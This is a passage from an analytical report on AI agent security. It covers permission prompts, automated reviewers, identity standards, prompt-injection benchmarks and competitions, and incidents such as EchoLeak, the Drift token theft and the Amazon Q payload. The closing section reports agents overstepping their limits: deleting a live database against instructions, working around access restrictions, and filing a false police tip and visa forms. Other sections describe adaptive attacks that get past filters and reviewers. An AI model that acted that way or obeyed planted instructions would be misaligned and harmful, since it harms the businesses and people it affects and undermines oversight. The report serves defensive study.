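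Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Awareness may not be the cause, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and grow used to the prompts. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

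Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of using an agent to save time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

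Both surveys rely on self-reports, and neither sample represents developers in general. Anthropic, which has records of actual use, reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose.

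People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of those actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second relied on an automated review. A third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether to allow each kind, be asked about it or never permit it.

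The standing rules gave the weakest protection, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than automated review. This was because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. These figures imply that about 60% of the overreach went ahead under standing rules and about 40% when people judged every action.

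Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were excessive, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. A real agent's requests are probably closer to those in Anthropic's test, where it is easy to stop paying attention.

Approval prompts can also leave out information that users need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. OpenAI's guide recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the system it would change and where any data would go.

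Users can also approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes Devin, a coding agent that asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished change. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, so they seem to read the plans, though they may be checking their quality rather than their safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

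### What vendors have changed

Frequent prompts can also lead people to turn off protection. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of staff had told Codex to allow every command that begins with "python", which lets it run almost any program.

Both companies have responded by having a model review many of the requests that used to go to a person. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a separate agent judges any action that would go outside the sandbox, and illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the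 seven refused actions and asked the user about the other three. Without the reviewer, it would have interrupted users 720 times.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview of a similar system in March. In August, the company made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Customers on its Enterprise plan still had to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

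In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic designed both studies and sells the product.

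The automated reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. OpenAI's missed about 10% of simulated cases in which an agent overstepped on its own, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI's reviewer shouldn't count as a guarantee of security and may not stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

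OpenAI's guide says that a model's review should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. Automated review seems reasonable for the coding agent's routine commands in a sandbox, but the code-hosting service should still block the agent from merging code.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reducing the number of approval prompts may not be enough for reviewers to catch dangerous commands, since Anthropic's testers missed about five in six even early in a session. It might still help them concentrate, because three requests in 10,000 actions leave plenty of time to read each one.

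### Which standards are finished

Much of the advice on agent identity comes from older standards for people and ordinary software, but those applying them to agents are mostly still drafts.

| Document | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* | Final | General principles for checking each request, wherever it comes from |
| OAuth 2.0 | Published standard | A way to give software limited access to an account without sharing the password |
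| IETF document on agent authentication | Draft | Advice on applying OAuth and related standards to agents |
| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Draft | Questions for a possible project |
| OWASP's top ten risks for agents | Published | A list of risks, with no technical specification to comply with |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways for agents to use existing standards instead of new protocols. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the proposal and replaced it with the group's own draft, so OpenAI's guide is out of date in describing it as an individual draft. Adoption means the group considers the work worth pursuing, but the text can still change.

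NIST is at an earlier stage. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. Booth, Fisher and colleagues published the paper in February as an initial public draft. It received over 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of the comments but no guideline. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI"), still describes the project as a possibility.

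Finishing the standards wouldn't show how well the controls work for agents. The case for task tokens, registries and gateways is based mostly on how attacks happen and on experience with other software. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the Five Eyes guidance reports whether companies that use these controls have fewer or less serious incidents. Yan's experiment is one of the few studies to measure what different permission systems block, and it used a simulated agent.

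### How far to deploy agents

The Five Eyes agencies advise restricting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because agents may behave unexpectedly, and companies can't yet test them well enough to rule this out. Small changes in wording can alter test results, tests capture only part of real conditions, and models may behave differently during tests. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them. Until standards and testing improve, the agencies want organisations to value reversibility over efficiency. They also suggest considering whether simpler automation could do the task, or whether the task is necessary at all.

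OpenAI's guide recommends giving an agent a narrow purpose at first and expanding its authority as the company gains evidence that the agent's limits work. Before each expansion, the security team should know what new authority the agent will get, confirm that someone has approved it, and make sure the team can still monitor the agent and recover from mistakes. The guide argues that controls which block legitimate work push people towards less secure alternatives. The many Claude Code sessions that skip permission checks support this, although they don't show that giving agents more authority is the right response.

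The two sides are closer than these summaries suggest. The agencies also recommend phased deployment, with access and autonomy increasing over time, and human approval for high-impact actions, which would seldom arise if agents did only low-risk work. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the co-authors, announced the guidance, it didn't mention the low-risk restriction. It said only that agents shouldn't have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems (CISA, 2026). But the guidance does include the restriction, and it adds that agents approved for low-risk tasks must not be able to move on to riskier ones by themselves.

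The remaining disagreement is largely about what a company can learn from testing. It can try to merge one of the coding agent's changes with the agent's credential to check whether the code-hosting service blocks the merge. If it does, it should keep blocking such merges however the model behaves, until someone changes the settings. A thousand jobs without an incident are much weaker evidence that the model will resist the next planted instruction. OpenAI's approach is therefore most convincing when the limits are outside the model and any remaining harm is reversible. The agencies' caution makes more sense for an agent that has to read secrets or take actions nobody can undo.

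Many developers have already gone further than the agencies advise. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 52% worked on projects with proprietary or confidential code, 38% on production systems and 32% on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. This last group approved actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action.

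## Experiments on hijacking agents and on defences

The controls around an agent matter most when its model follows a planted instruction. Researchers estimate how often this happens by planting instructions in simulated mailboxes, websites and code repositories, then counting how many the agents carry out. The rates for the best models fell sharply during 2026. But a rate means little unless we know who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attackers had and what the agent was doing.

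### How a test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark on which other researchers later tested FIDES and the seL4 design. Each test combines a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In the banking tests, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

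The researchers put the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an email or a file, and let the agent work with simulated tools. An ordinary program then inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes and separately scores whether the agent did the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. If a language model did the scoring, the planted text might hijack that model too.

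Both scores are necessary because an agent that refuses to do anything would get a perfect security score but be useless. An agent can also complete both the user's task and the attacker's, for example by paying the bill and then sending the attacker money.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attackers' goals, divided among office work, chat, travel and banking. Combining every user task with every goal in the same setting gives

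(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 cases.

In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Under 25% of attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents, and 8% succeeded when a filter checked for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. A low attack success rate can therefore be a sign of incompetence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check for this, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from its user.

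Researchers still use AgentDojo. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted others to add new attacks to AgentDojo for each new defence, because it is easy to build a defence that stops only the attacks its designers already know.

### Two competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a public competition with $171,800 in prizes. The UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Participants could attack an agent by chatting with it or by planting instructions in its data.

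More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of forbidden behaviour. Indirect injection worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. When the goal was a forbidden action, such as an unauthorised payment, the gap widened to 36.8% against 4.2%. The higher rates for indirect injection are a concern for the invoice agent, whose most likely attacker is a stranger sending email.

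The competition also shows how much a success rate depends on what the organisers count. They reported an overall rate of 12.7%, which is successes divided by user sessions. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%, which is lower presumably because a session can include several attempts.

They then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and with ten attempts most models approached 100%. Because these attacks had already worked, someone starting from scratch would need more attempts.

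Gray Swan's next competition tested only indirect injection and added a requirement that the agent hide what it had done. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker wins if the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether its reply showed any sign of the attack.

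Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For each model, successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked.

Because of the secrecy requirement, these rates understate the risk to companies. A manufacturer would still lose its money if the agent mentioned the false payment afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply revealed something in nearly half of those cases. The most resistant models, including Opus 4.5, took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

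In other ways the test made attacks easier than they would be in real life. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. That seems too strong, because more skilled attackers might have achieved higher rates, as one later did.

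### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

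The simplest defences change the text the model receives. One uses markers to set trusted text apart, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Other defences train the model to resist hijacking. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks also got past separate filters, beating three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

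A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted text. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know about MELON and 95% when they knew exactly how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also organised a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences. On a subset of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in 100%, while the researchers' automated search succeeded in 69%.

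The study tested whether the defences could be broken, so the researchers used plenty of computing power and didn't measure how much a criminal would need. Several of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model, rather than hijacking. None was an information-flow design like FIDES or CaMeL. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

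### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to attack other models and trained alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in the summer of 2026.

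This answers one of the criticisms in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues observed that image classifiers gained no real protection from training on a fixed set of attacks, but did when new attacks were generated throughout training, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI's method applies the same idea to language models.

In OpenAI's copy of the second Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

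Training against GPT-Red made attacks much less successful. One class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the new series. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals, either of which could have explained the improvement.

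Indirect injections remained more of a problem. Sol failed on 3.77% of attempts in OpenAI's tests. The next model, released in September, reduced this to 0.21%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with it. OpenAI has also retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score too well on them for the results to be informative.

### The Gray Swan benchmark in September 2026

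OpenAI and Anthropic now publish results from a benchmark that Gray Swan assembled from successful competition attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and OpenAI's covers 1,810. The table gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Published by |
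|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | not given | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | not given | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not given | not given | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had attack success rates between 24% and 53% at 15 attempts. A company that chooses a model on price could therefore have an agent far more vulnerable than one using the best-performing models in the comparison.

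Fable 5.1's impressive result is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, calculated from Anthropic's figures, so a few more would have changed the rate noticeably. Opus 4.8, an older model, handled 23% of the runs because Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests to it. This probably didn't distort the result much, since the two models failed at almost the same rate.

A more serious limitation is that nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports results only for models that competition participants didn't target, because attackers tailor their attacks to the models they target and those models then score worse. This makes the comparison among models fairer, but it means the table measures resistance to attacks written for other models, while a determined criminal could write one for the model a company uses. Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed tests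 can give a false sense of security, and it also runs tests in which attackers refine their methods.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

A model's success rate can vary widely between tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that model's results on an earlier Gray Swan test of especially strong attacks. VentureBeat reported results for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card.

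| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injections by GPT-Red, per attempt | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections, per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks, within 100 attempts | 63% |
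| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, within 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The number of attempts explains some of these differences, because the success rate per attempt differs from the chance that an attacker eventually succeeds.

The attacks also differ. The competition's 0.5% includes clumsy attempts by beginners, while the 4.7% comes from attacks that Gray Swan selected for their strength. Results also depend on what the attackers know, as the tests of MELON showed.

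The agent's tools can matter even more. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Fable 5.1 has the same weakness to a lesser degree, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 4.1% of screen-based scenarios, 0.3% of coding scenarios and none of those where it called tools directly. If the manufacturer's agent works through an accounting program's screen because the program offers no other way to connect, the coding result is little evidence of how well that agent would resist attacks.

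Results from the same benchmark may not be comparable over time. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, and Fable 5's had gone from 2.8% to 6.5%. Between the two results, Anthropic's version of the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had started to include its safety filters in the test. Anyone who compared one model's July result with another's September result could easily rank the models wrongly.

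A fair comparison has to keep the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge and the agent's tools the same. It should also use the same definition of success and the same version of the test.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

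1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A model ten times as resistant, with a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, would reduce this to about 10%. But the attacker could get back to 63% by making 1,000 attempts, which may cost very little if each one is an email.

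Real attack attempts aren't independent. A single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten, and never in the other nine. The average success rate is then 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the weak scenario and none of the others, so the overall rate is about 10%, not the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% chance per attempt. This is only partly reassuring for a company, because its own system may match the weak scenario.

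Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, and a text that works once will often work again. In the second Gray Swan competition, at least half of the successful attacks worked again on Claude and GPT models when the researchers repeated them, even though very few first attempts had succeeded.

Attacks that succeed against one model often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues found that 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds an attack like this can send it to thousands of companies, so it may be easy to use even if it was hard to find.

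Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker, as David C noted, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking. However, GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine suggests that an attacker who can build a good enough copy of the target can make the failed attempts in private, so the company may see only the attempt that works.

### Whether injection can become rare enough

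In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument by David C that prompt injection may never go away. The NCSC advises designers to rely mainly on limits enforced by ordinary software. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Both organisations therefore think the problem may be permanent, but they differ in how much they expect from training. The NCSC wants designers to concentrate on what the agent can do, while OpenAI is using a lot of computing power to make the model harder to fool.

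The results from 2026 support OpenAI on this point. A year earlier, there was good reason to doubt that training would help much. In the 2025 competition, a model's ability had little connection to its resistance, and Nasr and colleagues had shown that defences based on training failed against adaptive attacks. Since then, the rate on OpenAI's indirect tests has fallen by a factor of about 18 from one model to the next. On the Gray Swan benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's rate is less than a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

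In June 2026, Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which people had made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email assistant running on Opus 4.6, all of which failed. Willison thought training was making these attacks much harder, but still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage.

That caution is statistically reasonable. If the attempts were independent and equally strong, 6,000 failures would make a success rate above 0.05% unlikely, but a rate just below that could still produce several successes in 10,000 emails. Opus 5's record in browser tests, where attackers failed in all 129 scenarios, is weaker evidence. If attacks actually succeeded in 2% of such scenarios, a test of that size would still show no successes about 7% of the time. In its September card, Anthropic also reports that browser attacks developed against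 an older model still succeed against newer ones when its additional safeguards are off.

These results don't contradict the NCSC's argument about how models work. Training has made models less likely to follow planted instructions, but they still receive instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. High scores have also been misleading before. OpenAI's recent models were already doing very well on the common tests when GPT-Red successfully attacked nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. A stronger attacker may also succeed against GPT-6 Astra.

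The benefit of filters is less clear. Anthropic's products check incoming text for injections and separately check the agent's outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both checks. If each check missed 10% of attacks independently, only 1% would succeed. But the attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past both the model and its filter, even when the researchers combined several filters, so multiplying the rates is too optimistic. For Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Filters also block some legitimate messages, and stricter filters block more, because many successful injections look like ordinary business text.

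Whether injection is "rare enough" depends on what the agent can do. Suppose criminals send the manufacturer 1,000 planted instructions in a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of working. On average, one will succeed. If the payment system limits the agent to $20,000 a day and a clerk notices the theft that evening, the company might accept the risk in return for a year of automated invoices. If the agent can empty the main account, a 0.1% rate is far too high. If the attempts aren't independent, the average stays the same but the losses cluster, with perhaps several years without a theft and then a week in which the same text works every day.

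The 0.1% in this example comes from a benchmark, and nobody has published a comparable rate for attacks on working business systems. Gray Swan has made some progress towards measuring one. It repeated its competition five times between January and August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a further three-week contest, with large prizes, for indirect injections against production agent harnesses. These harnesses include the permissions and filters that customers use, so the results should reflect more of the protection around the model.

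## Vulnerabilities and incidents in deployed enterprise agents

Most of the public evidence about deployed agents consists of individual cases, whereas benchmarks test agents in simulated offices. In some cases, researchers found a flaw and the vendor fixed it. In others, an attacker broke in, or an agent did damage with no attacker involved.

When researchers demonstrate a flaw, they show that an attack was possible on a particular product at a particular time, but not that anyone has used it against a victim. Writers on agent security often don't distinguish demonstrated flaws from exploited ones. Chu, for example, introduces "three production incidents" but only describes what an attacker can do, with no date, victim or loss. Chu also counts a vulnerability in a browser extension as confirmation that attackers are exploiting agents' tools and connections.

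### Flaws that researchers found first

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. It searches these for relevant material and adds what it finds to the text its model receives. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could exploit this by sending one email. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to click on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context, the material the model is working from.

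Microsoft's existing defences against such attacks included a classifier trained to detect injections and a tool that removed links from Copilot's answers. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past both. Nasr and colleagues also got past combined filters in their experiments.

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison recognised the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He had seen simpler versions of the attack in a dozen products. Copilot is useless without private data and not much use if it ignores outside email, so the natural fix was to stop its answers from contacting or linking to addresses the company hadn't approved.

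Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The score measures how bad an attack could be, not whether one occurred. Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, about four months after the flaw was reported, and customers had nothing to install. The company says no attacker obtained users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. That statement carries some weight because Microsoft runs the service and can search its own records, but the company also has an interest in saying so.

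At Black Hat in August 2026, researchers from the security company Novee presented flaws affecting coding agents in CI/CD pipelines, the automated systems that test each proposed change to a program and can release it to customers. EchoLeak could only leak data, but these flaws could also let an attacker run commands and change code. On a public project, anyone can file a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single untrusted issue was enough to compromise workflows that used agents from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

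The effects differed by product. According to SC Media, an attacker could run code on the pipeline's machine through Anthropic's Claude Code, which might expose access tokens and let the attacker alter the repository. Google's Gemini CLI had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* adds that commands could run in Gemini CLI before the sandbox started, and that OpenAI's Codex passed an attacker's instructions from one workflow stage to the next.

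A better-trained model would help with only some of these problems. If a command runs before the sandbox starts, the model may never get a chance to refuse it. PointGuard AI found no confirmation of widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed the flaws, but that doesn't rule out that someone had used them.

Pipelines are attractive targets because they hold powerful credentials. Goel (2026) points out in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that an agent confined to a sandbox may still be able to start a workflow that runs outside it with production passwords. In Goel's small experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1, instructions planted in a repository led to unsafe behaviour in 9 of 10 runs. In another scenario, the agent accessed secrets stored in its environment variables, settings that any command on the machine can read, in all 10 runs. Goel designed these scenarios to bring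 out the risks, so the rates don't apply to ordinary pipelines. The results still suggest giving no secrets and only read access to any job that a stranger can start.

### Breaches, and what the attackers broke into

In 2025, thieves stole data through Drift, an AI chat agent made by the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift uses OAuth tokens in place of passwords to connect to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their client records. The thieves had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June and took the tokens from there, according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

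Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August, at the latest count, the thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts with ordinary database queries. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to cloud services. They also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

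The theft did not require deceiving Drift's model. It would have happened the same way if the model had been immune to prompt injection, or if Drift had been a web form with no model.

The tokens still worked more than a month after the thieves' reported access to the development platform ended. Short expiry times alone might not have helped, because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which a service uses to get new access tokens. Narrower permissions and a limit on bulk exports would have reduced the loss, since a chat agent rarely needs to copy a company's entire client list.

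The best-documented breach of 2026 also depended mainly on ordinary weaknesses. For a week in February and March, a bot called hackerbot-claw attacked the pipelines of major open-source projects, including some from Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. The security company StepSecurity investigated and identified five techniques, according to AppSec Adventures' *hackerbot-claw* (2026). Four exploited mistakes in how workflows handle contributions from strangers, and the fifth was a prompt injection aimed at Claude Code agents that review proposed changes.

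In the most severe case, the bot stole a personal access token. It also took over the repository of Trivy, a popular security scanner, according to Resilient Cyber's *Week of March 2, 2026* (2026). StepSecurity described the bot as autonomous, so this was an attack by an AI agent, though mostly not an attack on one. A count of "AI agent incidents" that combines attacks by agents with attacks on them would be hard to interpret.

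In July 2025, an outsider tampered with the extension for Amazon Q, a coding agent that developers can install in their editor. The attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to get malicious text into an official release. The text instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, so the attack combined an ordinary software compromise with a payload aimed at the model. Amazon said that an error in the code had stopped the payload from running and that customers' systems were unaffected.

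The damage in these breaches came from stolen or badly restricted credentials, and none of it required an agent to misread an email or web page. To avoid a repeat, a company should therefore start by securing its build systems and tokens. Goel analyses how agents work and similarly attributes many of the risks to excessive permissions and inherited credentials rather than to new kinds of flaw.

Agents still contribute to the problem, because each new one may need tokens like Drift's. In July 2026, the security company Sophos warned that attackers were targeting the credentials around AI systems (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*). Sophos cited BeyondTrust research in which the number of active agents in companies grew by 466.7% in a year. That figure doesn't show how many agents have had their credentials stolen.

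### Harm with no attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a service for building software, deleted a live business database. The investor Jason Lemkin, who was using the agent, had told it not to make any changes. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. With that separation, the agent could have deleted only a test copy.

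Most of the detailed accounts of such harm come from AI developers' own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four kinds. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

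On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the tip form on a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and stated that it might have information about a case, Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*. Its job was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who first heard of it when Anthropic contacted them in October. Claude agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*.

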